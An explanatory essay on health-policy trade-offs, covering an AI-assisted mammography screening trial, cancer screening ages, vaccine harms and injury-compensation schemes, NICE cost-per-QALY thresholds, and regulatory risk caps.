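A better way of reading mammograms could reduce missed cancers without adding false alarms. Gommers and colleagues tested this with nearly 106,000 Swedish women. For half of the women, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. For the other half, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

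Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. Radiologists also had less reading to do. The main outcome, the rate of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial was designed to show only that the rate with AI was not more than 20 percent higher. The result met that standard narrowly, since the confidence interval allowed for a rate up to 18 percent higher.

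These rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Yet over the next two years, only 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 were diagnosed in the AI group. Chance may explain part of the mismatch. Otherwise, most of the extra cancers would have gone unnoticed for at least two years without AI, and some might never have caused harm. Sensitivity can't show whether the extra cancers were harmful, because overdiagnosed cancers count as successes in the calculation. It is reassuring that AI improved sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. If AI is finding dangerous cancers earlier, women screened with it should have fewer cancers at later screenings.

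### The case against screening more people

Opponents of wider screening argue that it is certain to harm healthy people and saves very few lives. When the final results of the British trial of women in their forties came out, critics quoted in The BMJ's *Breast cancer* said it was misleading to claim that such screening saves lives. They pointed out that treatment had improved greatly since the trial began, so a cancer found later is now less likely to kill. The American estimate of 1.3 deaths averted per 1,000 is less open to this objection because the models allow for newer treatments.

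Critics can also point out that the mammography trials, even when pooled, showed no fall in deaths from all causes. A count of breast cancer deaths alone would leave out any overdiagnosed women killed by treatment. But the trials were too small to show a fall of the expected size. Suppose a trial screens 50,000 women and leaves another 50,000 unscreened, and 3 percent of each group would die during the trial without screening. If screening prevents one death per 1,000 women, it saves 50 lives, but chance alone typically makes the two groups differ by about 55 deaths. The lack of a fall in total deaths is therefore weak evidence against screening, though the trials can't rule out some deaths from treatment.

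False alarms are common but usually resolved quickly. According to the Task Force's figures, starting mammograms at 40 instead of 50 gains about 44 years of life per 1,000 women, or 32 days for each extra false alarm. A woman who would give up more than that to avoid a false alarm would do better to wait until 50. Most women would probably accept the false alarm, though about 7 percent of those screened every two years have a biopsy because of one within ten years.

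Overdiagnosis is a stronger reason for caution, partly because nobody knows how common it is. The American models estimate that screening from 40 to 74 overdiagnoses between 4 and 37 women per 1,000. That range runs from two women saved for each one overdiagnosed to more than four overdiagnosed for each one saved. *Extending Age Ranges in Breast Cancer Screening in Four European Countries* estimates only 3 per 1,000 for screening every two years from 50 to 69.

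Women can weigh this for themselves because screening, unlike obeying a speed limit, is optional. In England, 36 percent of women don't take up their first invitation. If a program doesn't invite women in their forties, those who can't pay for a private mammogram don't get that choice.

The argument against widening is weaker for bowel cancer, because screening can prevent the disease as well as detect it, by finding polyps that doctors can remove. Lowering England's cutoff to 80 should send about 28,000 more people a year for follow-up procedures, and roughly nine in ten of them will have neither cancer nor a high-risk polyp. About 49 more people will have a bleed or a perforated bowel. In the long run, 867 fewer people will die of bowel cancer each year.

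## May a vaccine that kills a few be given to millions?

Health authorities recommend some vaccines that they know will disable or kill a few recipients, because the disease would do far more harm. When the disease becomes rare or a safer vaccine is available, they may restrict the vaccine or stop using it. The United States and Britain pay some people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault.

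Most people who take a risky drug are already ill, but people who get vaccines are usually healthy, and many are babies. Some would never have caught the disease. A vaccination program also causes injuries directly, whereas the deaths attributed to starting screening at 50 are mostly ones that earlier screening would have prevented. Doctors can sometimes identify the people a vaccine has harmed, for example by finding the vaccine's own strain of virus in a child whom the oral polio vaccine has paralyzed, while the people it saves are known only as a statistic.

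### Polio: a vaccine that outlived the disease

The oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that multiplies in the gut. This gives strong immunity there, which helps stop children from passing polio on. The weakened virus can also spread to other people and immunize them. Very rarely, the virus paralyzes the vaccinated child or someone in close contact with the child. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put the risk at one case for every 2.4 million doses distributed. At four doses per child, that is about one case for every 600,000 children.

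In 1952, before there was a vaccine, polio paralyzed about 21,000 Americans. The few cases a year caused by vaccination were a very small toll by comparison. But by 1979 vaccination had stopped polio from spreading in the United States, and every case that began there afterward came from the oral vaccine. CDC's *Notice to Readers* counted 144 of them, or about seven a year.

Stopping vaccination would have let polio return from abroad. The alternative was an injected vaccine made from killed virus, which cannot cause polio but gives weaker immunity in the gut. In 1997 CDC's advisory committee on vaccines recommended two injected doses followed by two oral ones. According to AAFP's *ACIP Issues Updated Recommendations for Polio Vaccine*, the risk of paralysis is 7 to 21 times higher with the first oral dose than with later ones. The 1997 schedule avoids most of that danger because a child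 already has some protection from the injections before the first oral dose. In June 1999 the committee voted to use only the injected vaccine from 2000, with eight in favor and one abstaining.

*Vaccine policy changes and epidemiology of poliomyelitis in the United States* reports that the oral vaccine paralyzed 59 people between 1990 and 1999, and nobody after the switch. Thirteen of those cases occurred from 1997 on, all linked to the old oral-only schedule.

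The committee could probably have acted sooner. CDC's *Paralytic Poliomyelitis* explains that the committee changed its recommendation partly because progress toward worldwide eradication had made imported polio less likely. The risk of imported polio was a reasonable argument for waiting in the 1980s, when the virus still circulated in Latin America, but a weaker one in the mid-1990s, after the disease had disappeared from the region.

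### Rotavirus: a vaccine withdrawn within 14 months

In August 1998, US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhea in small children. By July 1999, CDC had received reports of 15 vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which the bowel folds in on itself and becomes blocked. According to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*, the agency told doctors and parents to postpone vaccination. In October, CDC's advisory committee withdrew its recommendation and the manufacturer, Wyeth, took the vaccine off the market.

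CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* estimates that the vaccine caused one or two extra bowel blockages per 10,000 infants. Vaccinating all of the roughly 4 million babies born in the United States each year would have caused 400 to 800 blockages. Most babies recover if treated quickly. Dr. Greene's *Rotavirus Vaccine and Intussusception*, on a pediatrician's website, gives 99 reported cases by September 1999, including two deaths, and says rotavirus killed about 20 American children a year. If about 2 percent of the blockages were fatal, as in those reports, the vaccine would have killed 8 to 16 babies a year, at the high end nearly as many as the disease. This estimate is very rough, because some of the 99 babies would have become ill anyway and publicity probably brought in more reports.

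In poorer countries, rotavirus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year. If one child in 250 died of it and a vaccine prevented half of those deaths, vaccinating 10,000 children would save 20 lives and cause one or two blockages. The vaccine would be well worth using even if every blockage were fatal. But Wyeth had stopped selling RotaShield, and a health minister would have struggled to defend giving children a vaccine that Americans had rejected. Replacements became available in the mid-2000s, after trials that each enrolled more than 60,000 babies to look for the same rare harm.

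### AstraZeneca: a cutoff that moves with the epidemic

The AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine can cause a rare syndrome of blood clots combined with a shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. In April 2021, Medical Xpress (2021) reported four to six cases per million doses and said about a quarter of those patients had died. That is 1 to 1.5 deaths per million doses.

The clots were more common in younger people, whom COVID-19 seldom killed. Britain's vaccine advisers therefore recommended in April 2021 that healthy adults under 30 have a different vaccine if possible, and in May they raised the age to 40. The first decision came with a comparison from Cambridge University's Winton Centre, *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021). For every 100,000 people vaccinated, it compared the clots with the intensive care (ICU) admissions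 the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks. The middle columns below assume that 2 people in 10,000 catch the virus each day, roughly the British rate in March 2021.

| Age | ICU admissions prevented | Serious clots caused | Daily infections per 10,000 at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
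| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

The last column follows from the others if the benefit rises in proportion to infections while the clot risk stays the same. At 4 infections per 10,000 a day, the vaccine prevents more ICU admissions than it causes clots in every age group in the table. At 2, this is true only for people over 30, at 0.5 only for those over 40, and at 0.1 only for those over 50. The Winton Centre's figures for a medium infection rate show the same effect, with 2.2 ICU admissions prevented among people in their twenties, twice the number of clots.

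Australia had very little COVID-19. In its first wave, about 29 people per 100,000 caught the virus over 16 weeks, or 0.03 per 10,000 a day. At that rate, the AstraZeneca vaccine's risks and benefits would be roughly equal even for people in their sixties. Australian advisers preferred the Pfizer vaccine for adults under 60, according to the University of Western Australia's *Benefits of AstraZeneca vaccine outweigh risks* (2021). When the Delta variant spread through Sydney in July 2021, the advisers urged all adults there to consider any available vaccine, including AstraZeneca's.

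The cutoff also depends on how soon people can get another vaccine. If one is two weeks away, getting AstraZeneca's now adds only two weeks of protection, an eighth of the benefit in the table. At the March 2021 infection rate, that prevents about 0.3 ICU admissions per 100,000 people in their thirties, while the vaccine causes 0.8 clots. For people in their forties, it prevents about 0.7 ICU admissions per 100,000 and causes 0.5 clots. The cutoff is then 40 instead of 30, ignoring the other vaccine's side effects. A country with no other vaccine on the way would have to use 30.

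The comparison leaves out the difference in how deadly ICU admissions and clots are, as well as any protection for other people. It also uses the current infection rate as a forecast, although a vaccine given when infections are low may protect someone in the next wave.

The restriction may itself have caused deaths by frightening people away from a vaccine that was safe for almost everyone, especially in countries that depended on it. But in England, almost 87 percent of adults had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by July 2021, so any loss of confidence there was probably small. Hiding the risk could also have damaged trust more once people found out.

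### No-fault payment in the United States

In the early 1980s, American parents brought many lawsuits over injuries they blamed on the whooping cough vaccine. Several manufacturers left the market, and officials feared shortages. Congress responded in 1986 with the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays people for vaccine injuries without requiring proof that a manufacturer or doctor was at fault. It also protects manufacturers, because people must apply to the program before they can sue.

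Claimants file against the health secretary in a federal court. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If an injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, the claimant has to prove that it did, as PolicyRisk's *Fresh Batch of Vaccine Injury Claims Hits Federal List* explains.

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) runs the program, which covers medical costs, lost wages and lawyers' fees, and pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering (HRSA, 2025). The payment for a death is $250,000. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents on each dose for every disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25.

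By August 2026, the program had found 13,310 claims eligible for compensation, dismissed 13,360 and paid about $5.6 billion (HRSA, 2026), or roughly $420,000 per successful claim. From 2006 to 2024, it compensated 11,050 people while Americans received more than 5 billion doses. HRSA describes this as about one person per million doses, but its figures give about two. At $420,000 each, compensation comes to a little under a dollar a dose, so the tax works much like an insurance premium.

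A payment doesn't prove that a vaccine caused the injury. The program compensated 1,452 of the 1,713 claims it decided between June 2024 and November 2025 (Pearlman, *Report from the Department of Justice*, 2025). In 691 of those cases, the government settled without conceding the claim.

COVID-19 vaccines have been covered by a separate, much less generous program for emergency medical products, which pays nothing for pain and suffering and gives people only a year to file. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the program had received 14,760 claims, including some for other products such as drugs and ventilators. It had paid 90 and denied 7,855, and 6,756 were still pending. To move a vaccine into the main program, Congress must tax it and the health secretary must add it by regulation.

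Under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime anti-vaccine activist, CDC stopped recommending several vaccines for every child in January 2026, including the current rotavirus vaccines. Medical groups challenged the change in court. In October Kennedy's department announced four initiatives to improve the reporting, tracking, research and treatment of possible vaccine injuries (Gleeson, 2026, *HHS launches 4 new vaccine injury research, reporting initiatives*). Better tracking could reveal rare harms sooner, as reports did with RotaShield. But a report shows only that someone fell ill after a vaccination, so researchers still have to compare vaccinated people with similar unvaccinated people.

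### Britain's fixed payment

Britain set up its Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme in 1979, after a similar scare over the whooping cough vaccine. A lawyer for injured people told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that one purpose was to improve public confidence in vaccination. The taxpayer-funded scheme makes a single payment of £120,000, whether the person is disabled or has died. It does not pay separately for lost earnings or funerals, according to the University of Oxford's *United Kingdom Covid Vaccine NFCS*.

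Claimants must show that the vaccine probably caused the disability and that the disability is severe, meaning at least 60 percent on an official scale. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme* (2026), people had made 22,079 claims over COVID-19 vaccines by October 2025. By the end of 2025, the scheme had made 246 awards, totalling about £30 million.

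In April 2026 the Covid inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, concluded that the Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme was "not sufficiently supportive". Her recommendations include raising the payment at least in line with inflation, increasing it every year after that, and varying it with the severity of the injury, according to *Covid Inquiry calls for reform of Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme* (2026) by Leigh Day, a law firm that represents claimants. Ministers promised in October to reform the scheme, according to Cedar News' *Covid vaccine compensation scheme set for overhaul after Inquiry criticism* (2026).

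### Does the public owe the injured anything?

Hallett argues in *Module 4 Chair’s Statement* that the state must support people harmed by a vaccine because it asks people to get vaccinated "in part to protect others". On this view, everyone who benefited should share the burden instead of leaving it to the few who were hurt. COVID-19 vaccines saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023, according to a study Hallett cites.

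The argument works well for the oral polio vaccine, which protected whole communities, but it doesn't explain why both countries also cover tetanus, which people don't catch from one another. It is also weaker for COVID-19 vaccines than many people assumed in early 2021. Triggle and Reed report in *Vaccines a huge success, but public trust must be earned* that evidence soon mounted that the vaccines had only a limited ability to stop infections and mainly protected the people who took them.

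Another reason to compensate people harmed by a vaccine is that they trusted official advice. This reason applies even if the vaccine protects nobody else. The case is stronger when the state pressures people to be vaccinated. In 2021 the British government required care home workers in England to be vaccinated, so some had to choose between the vaccine and their job. A writer in UnHerd (2026) criticizes the inquiry for basing its case for payment on official recommendations while neglecting mandates.

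Someone disabled by COVID-19 or by an ordinary prescription drug may need just as much help and get no such payment. Generous disability support for everyone would reduce this unfairness, but people who took a risk at the state's request would still have a special claim. Paying them is also cheap. Britain's 246 awards cost less than 25 pence for each of the 132 million COVID-19 vaccinations it gave in 2021.

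### Low, narrow and slow payments

Britain has not raised its £120,000 payment since 2007, and inflation alone would have taken it above £200,000. Chris Chope's *Chris Seeks Assessment For Inflationary Increase For Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme* quotes a previous government's defense that the payment is not compensation, was never meant to cover a lifetime of care, and leaves people free to sue. But a lawsuit can take years and requires proof that the vaccine was defective, and a vaccine may not be legally defective if its maker disclosed the rare side effect. The 48 Leigh Day clients suing AstraZeneca therefore face a much harder task than someone applying to a no-fault scheme.

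Under the 60 percent threshold, a person assessed as 59 percent disabled gets nothing, while someone assessed as 60 percent disabled gets the full amount. Graded payments would remove this abrupt cutoff but would require more medical assessments and lead to more disputes.

The low success rate is weaker evidence of unfairness. Only about 1 percent of British COVID-19 claims have led to a payment, but when a country vaccinates tens of millions of adults, thousands will by chance have a stroke or heart attack in the following weeks. A scheme that paid all of them would mostly be paying for injuries with other causes. The American program is looser and probably pays many people whose injuries had nothing to do with a vaccine. That seems the better mistake when the sums are small and the alternative is to turn away people whom a vaccine did injure.

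Delay is harder to excuse, because people who can no longer work need money soon. In June 2026, more than five years after COVID-19 vaccination began, almost half of all claims ever made to the American emergency program were still undecided.

No payment can compensate a person killed by a vaccine, so a compensation scheme can't make up for recommending the wrong one. The American death payment is still the $250,000 in the 1986 law, less than a fiftieth of the $14.2 million at which the transport department values preventing one death. The two figures measure different things, but even the larger sum wouldn't help the person who died. In March 2021, a healthy 25-year-old in Britain was safer waiting two weeks for a different vaccine, however much the government would have paid the family.

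## How much should a health service pay for a year of healthy life?

The NHS in England will usually pay for a new medicine if each extra year of healthy life costs no more than £25,000 to £35,000. Existing NHS services probably produce an extra year for £15,000 or less. Because the NHS has a fixed budget, paying for an expensive new medicine leaves less money for other patients. They can lose more health than the people who take the medicine gain, and some of them die sooner.

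### Counting healthy years

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether new treatments are worth their cost to the NHS. It measures their benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health or, for example, two years at half of full health.

Researchers usually measure a patient's health with EQ-5D, a short questionnaire. According to NICE, patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Researchers have also asked the public how good or bad different states of health would be, and they use those judgments to turn each patient's answers into a single number, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0.

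Suppose a patient on existing treatment will live four years at 0.5, which is 2 QALYs. With a new drug she will live five years at 0.7, which is 3.5 QALYs. The drug adds 1.5 QALYs, and if it adds £36,000 to the cost of her care, then:

cost per QALY = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs = £36,000 ÷ 1.5 = £24,000

Analysts subtract any savings, such as those from fewer hospital stays, from the extra cost. Trials seldom last until patients die, so analysts need models to predict the rest of each patient's life. NICE normally discounts later costs and benefits by 3.5 percent a year, so a healthy year 20 years away counts for about half as much as one now.

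NICE's committees generally approve a treatment whose cost per QALY is below the bottom of the range. Within the range, they look for firmer evidence or benefits not counted in the QALYs. Above the range, they usually refuse unless the company cuts its price or an exception applies. NICE (2025) recommends 91 percent of the medicines it evaluates, about 70 a year. The NHS must then fund them, normally within three months.

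### What the same money would have bought

The NHS gets no extra money when NICE approves a medicine. If it spends £10 million on a medicine that costs £30,000 per QALY, patients gain about 333 QALYs. If its other services produce a QALY for every £13,000, the same money would have bought about 769, so patients overall lose about 436. The loss might mean longer waits for scans or fewer nurses on a ward, and the patients affected will rarely know why.

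The £13,000 figure comes from Claxton, Rice and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*. They compared local health bodies across England that spent different amounts on groups of diseases, and estimated how much extra spending reduced deaths from them. Areas with sicker people tend to get more money, which can make spending look useless or even harmful, so the researchers adjusted for need. They then converted the effect on deaths into QALYs. Their central estimate was £12,936 per QALY at 2008 spending levels, with an 89 percent chance that the true figure was below £20,000.

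The Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organization that receives drug industry funding, accepted that NICE's threshold should match the cost of producing a QALY elsewhere in the NHS. But OHE (2015) objected that the researchers had to make many strong assumptions because they lacked data. The conversion from deaths to QALYs is probably the weakest step. Much NHS care relieves pain or disability without preventing deaths, and the researchers had to infer its benefits from the effect of spending on mortality.

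Other estimates from the same research group go as low as £6,000, and the health department uses £15,000 when it assesses its own policies. NICE based its original range of £20,000 to £30,000 on the judgment of its early committees and advisers, not on such evidence, according to Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*.

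The estimates already reflect what managers did when they had a little more or less to spend. Cutting the least useful services first would therefore make the loss smaller than estimated only if managers chose their cuts better than before.

### Two decades of new medicines

Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Population-health impact of new drugs recommended by the National Institute for Health*, applied this reasoning to 183 drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. They took each drug's cost and benefit per patient from NICE's documents where they could, and estimated the number of patients from sales. For each drug they then calculated:

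net effect = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ £15,000)

About 20 million patients received the drugs, which added 3.75 million QALYs and cost the NHS an extra £75.1 billion. At £15,000 per QALY, the same money would have produced 5 million QALYs in other services, a net loss of about 1.25 million QALYs. Cancer drugs accounted for a loss of 870,000 QALYs, while drugs for infections and some other conditions produced a net gain.

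For example, in 2010 NICE approved trastuzumab for advanced stomach cancer at a cost of £43,206 per QALY. For every QALY that patients gained from the drug, other patients lost 2.88.

The result depends heavily on the £15,000 figure. The drugs cost an average of about £20,000 per QALY, so they would have done more good than harm if the NHS's other services cost more than that per QALY. At £30,000, the net loss becomes a gain of about 1.25 million QALYs. The evidence suggests the true figure is below £20,000, but this estimate is much less certain than the precise totals may make it seem.

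Drugs also become cheaper when their patents expire and other companies can make them. Naci and colleagues still found a net loss when they assumed price cuts of up to 90 percent for drugs that had cheap copies. But only 35 of the 183 drugs had such copies by 2020, so the study leaves out later savings on the rest. It also leaves out rebates that companies paid the government. However, it may overstate the drugs' benefits, because most cancer drugs had not yet been shown to prolong life when NICE assessed them.

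### A higher limit, as part of a trade deal

In December 2025 the British government agreed to increase NICE's range from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 as part of a trade deal with the United States. It also promised to raise spending on new medicines from 0.3 percent of national income to at least 0.6 percent by 2036. In return, the United States agreed to charge no tariffs on British medicines for at least three years.

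Ministers had no power to set the range until March 24, when the UK government (2026) brought into force regulations that let them direct NICE to use a particular standard threshold. Under the regulations, NICE need not consult anyone on the resulting changes to its procedures. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government to implement changes to NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* reports that 76 percent of respondents to the government's consultation opposed dropping the duty to consult. The new range took effect in April.

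NICE expects the higher range to allow three to five more approvals a year. In a July letter to Parliament's health committee, the health secretary, James Murray (2026), said NICE had already approved nine medicines that would probably have failed under the old range. Some of these may have come from a backlog, since NICE had paused decisions that the change might affect. In November the industry's trade association estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

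The effect on prices may matter more than the extra approvals. If a drug adds 2 QALYs, its maker could previously charge up to £60,000 more than existing treatment and stay within the range. That limit is now £70,000. The patient gets the same drug at either price, but at £15,000 per QALY, the extra £10,000 would have bought other patients two-thirds of a QALY.

The industry had wanted a range of £40,000 to £50,000 to make up for two decades of inflation. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues reply that the threshold should depend on how much health the NHS can produce with its money, which need not follow inflation. They seem right, since the old range was already above most estimates of what the NHS spends to produce a year of healthy life.

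### How many deaths?

*Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (Cross, Claxton and Hill, The BMJ, July 2026) gives the highest published estimate of the toll. It assumes that the government would meet its spending targets without increasing the NHS budget. New medicines would then take an extra £44.7 billion from other care in England by 2036, causing about 229,000 deaths, mostly from heart, lung and digestive diseases and cancer. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that each £1 billion a year diverted in this way would cause about 4,500 deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs annually.

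Murray rejects the estimate of deaths. He points out that spending on new medicines would have risen anyway, so the deal accounts for only part of the increase. He also says the government may provide more money, and the estimate leaves out the benefits of the medicines.

The first and last objections are sound. Cross and colleagues compared the deal with a future in which new medicines stayed at 0.3 percent of national income, and they didn't subtract the medicines' health benefits from the loss. But those benefits would probably not offset the loss. If the whole £44.7 billion bought new treatments at £30,000 per QALY, patients would gain about 1.5 million QALYs, while other services would lose about 3 million at £15,000 per QALY. The promise of more money doesn't change this much, because the government could spend that money on other care too.

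The total of 229,000 deaths is also less certain than it looks. It works out at one death for every £195,000, but elsewhere in the article Cross and colleagues use £153,000, which would give about 290,000 deaths.

Another critique, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, applies the same method to recent pay rises for hospital doctors and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths. The paper treats this result as absurd, partly because nobody knows how many doctors would have quit or gone on strike without the rises. The trade deal involves the same uncertainty, since drug companies might have launched fewer medicines in Britain without it. But the comparison doesn't show that the NHS could fund either one without losing other care. Cutting operations to fund a pay rise can also cause deaths, even if the rise is worth giving.

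A government may reasonably accept some loss of health for the sake of exports and jobs. OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold* argues that elected ministers should set the limit for this reason, but that they should publish their evidence. The government puts the cost at about £1 billion over its current spending period but has refused to release its full assessment. In September the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, to investigate, according to pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* (2026).

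### Patients whose QALYs count for more

In principle, a QALY counts the same whoever gets it, but NICE makes exceptions. From 2009 it accepted costs of up to about £50,000 per QALY for treatments that extended the lives of people close to death. *NICE's new methods* (Charlton, Lomas and Mitchell, 2022) connects this to the criticism NICE had received for rejecting several cancer drugs.

In 2022 NICE replaced that exception with extra weight for severe disease. NICE had found no evidence that the public especially values treatment at the end of life, but some evidence that it values treating very severe conditions. Severity depends on how many QALYs patients will lose under existing care, compared with other people of the same age and sex. Under the 2022 rules, a treatment's QALYs count 1.2 times if patients lose at least 12 QALYs or at least 85 percent of the QALYs they would otherwise have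 had, and 1.7 times if they lose at least 18 QALYs or at least 95 percent.

Suppose a young woman could normally expect 20 more QALYs but will have only one because of her disease. She loses 19, so the higher weight applies, and a limit of £35,000 becomes £59,500. An old man who could expect eight and will have one loses only seven, but that is 87.5 percent of what he could expect, so his limit rises from £35,000 to £42,000.

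The evidence on public opinion is mixed. Naci and colleagues cite surveys that found no support for favoring patients in this way. OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* found that the public would give extra weight to less severe conditions than NICE does. A practical problem is that nobody knows exactly which patients lose out when the NHS pays more, and some may be just as ill as those NICE is trying to favor.

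The biggest exception is for very rare diseases, where NICE accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. The limit rises above £100,000 only when a treatment adds more than ten QALYs per patient, and reaches £300,000 at 30. If other care produces a QALY for £15,000, each QALY bought at these prices means other patients lose between 7 and 20.

NICE defends this by saying that it is hard to develop medicines and gather evidence for such small groups. That explains why companies need high prices, but not why a child with a rare disease has a stronger claim to help than an equally sick child with a common one. The small number of patients does limit the total loss.

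### The duty to rescue

When NICE rejects a drug, the patients who wanted it can appear on television, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lost care to pay for it. In 1986 the ethicist Albert Jonsen used the term "rule of rescue" for the widespread feeling that we must save an identifiable person from death, whatever the cost. On this view, a health service that withholds an effective drug from a dying woman abandons her, and no calculation about other people makes that acceptable.

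Oregon's legislature faced this objection in 1987, after it stopped paying for certain transplants for poor patients. The same money could provide prenatal care for about 1,500 women. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukemia, died that December while his family was trying to raise $100,000 for a bone marrow transplant. His story made national news, but no reporter could have identified a baby who survived because of the prenatal care.

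The main reply is that the other patients are just as real. NICE took this position in guidance published in 2008, advising its committees to consider the needs of anonymous patients who have nobody to argue for them. Also, someone who jumps into a river to save a child takes the risk herself, whereas a health service that pays £43,000 per QALY for a cancer drug leaves less money to treat other patients, some of whom will also die.

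This reply is strong when the other patients lose as much as the first patient would gain, but weaker when each loses only a little, such as by waiting an extra week for a hip operation. Many people would accept a great deal of small inconvenience to save one life, but a QALY calculation adds up the inconvenience, so enough of it can outweigh the life.

The health service can meet a narrower duty, to patients already taking a drug, at less cost. When NICE decides against a drug, it normally lets these patients continue. They have made plans around a treatment their doctors gave them, so taking it away would abandon them in a more personal way than never offering it.

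### Disability and American law

Disability groups object that QALYs make disabled people's lives count for less. Suppose two drugs each add ten years of life. The first treats a disease that leaves people paralyzed, with their health scored at 0.5, so the drug adds 5 QALYs. The second treats people whose health is scored at 0.9, so it adds 9. With a limit of £30,000 per QALY, NICE could pay up to £150,000 per patient for the first drug and £270,000 for the second. The scores also come from the general public, and people who have never been disabled often imagine disability as worse than disabled people say it is.

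Defenders reply that NICE judges treatments for whole groups, so a paralyzed woman with breast cancer can get the same cancer drug as anyone else. QALYs also help disabled people by crediting treatments that improve their lives. A drug that raises a patient's score from 0.5 to 0.8 for ten years adds 3 QALYs, but it would add nothing if analysts counted only years of life.

These points don't resolve the objection about life-extending drugs for disabling diseases. Severity weights may narrow the gap, but only for some patients. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American research group, also publishes a measure that gives every added year of life the same score. Under that measure, both drugs in the example would get equal credit, but a drug would get no extra credit for making the added years healthier. That drawback seems acceptable, at least when the measure is used to check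 decisions where the two measures disagree.

After Coby Howard's death, Oregon ranked hundreds of treatments to decide which ones its program for the poor would cover. The federal government rejected the plan in 1992, saying the state had used a public survey about quality of life that undervalued disabled people. Oregon revised the list and won approval the next year.

In 2010 the Affordable Care Act barred Medicare, the federal program for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover. In 2022 Congress applied a similar restriction to Medicare's drug price negotiations. A 2024 federal rule barred health programs that receive federal money from denying or limiting care based on measures that give less value to extending disabled people's lives. Researchers can still calculate QALYs, and private insurers can consider them in many of their decisions.

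The restrictions protect disabled patients from one kind of unfair refusal, but they don't remove the opportunity cost. When Medicare pays a very high price for a small benefit, the money comes from taxpayers and members' premiums. Other Americans go without care because they can't afford insurance or their share of a bill. Their losses are harder to trace than those from a NICE refusal, and no official has to justify them.

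## Is there a risk no one may be made to bear?

Some regulators set a risk cap, a limit on individual risk that no benefit can justify exceeding. In Britain, the usual cap is a yearly chance of death of one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for the public. A Dutch cap for people who live near hazardous sites is 100 times stricter than the British one for the public. Caps protect the few people who are most exposed. But a cap doesn't depend on how many people are exposed, so following one can lead to more deaths in total.

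### Ruling options out

A regulator with a cap can still compare costs and benefits, but only among the options that pass:

choose the option with the greatest net benefit, provided that nobody's risk exceeds the cap

Suppose a company proposes three designs for a fuel depot. The cheapest has a net benefit of £50 million and gives the nearest household a yearly risk of one in 2,000. A safer design has a net benefit of £40 million and a risk of one in 20,000, and the safest has a net benefit of £10 million and a risk of one in a million. If the regulator caps the risk at one in 10,000, it picks the £40 million design, and it would do so even if the cheapest design had a net benefit of £500 million.

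A cap doesn't tell the company how far below it to go. Most regulators therefore add a duty to keep reducing risk.

### Britain's three bands

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, divides risks into three bands. It first used them for nuclear power stations, according to its guidance on major accident hazards, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended them to other industries in 2001. Risks in the top band are unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances. Risks of death below one in a million a year are "broadly acceptable", and HSE doesn't usually ask for more precautions. In between, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable.

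The Court of Appeal explained "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in a case about a miner named Edwards who died when the side of an unsupported underground road collapsed. It held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose a chemical works exposes each of 200 neighbors to a yearly risk of death of one in 20,000, and a new valve would halve that risk for 20 years, preventing 0.1 expected deaths. At £2 million per death prevented, roughly the value British agencies use, the benefit is worth £200,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the valve if it cost more. HSE has no fixed multiple for gross disproportion, but at a public inquiry in the 1980s it suggested two for low risks to the public and up to ten for high ones. With a multiple of ten, the company would have to buy the valve unless it cost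 more than £2 million.

In practice, the duty to reduce risk matters much more than the caps. British workers have about a one in 250,000 chance a year of dying in an accident at work, so few jobs come near the cap of one in 1,000.

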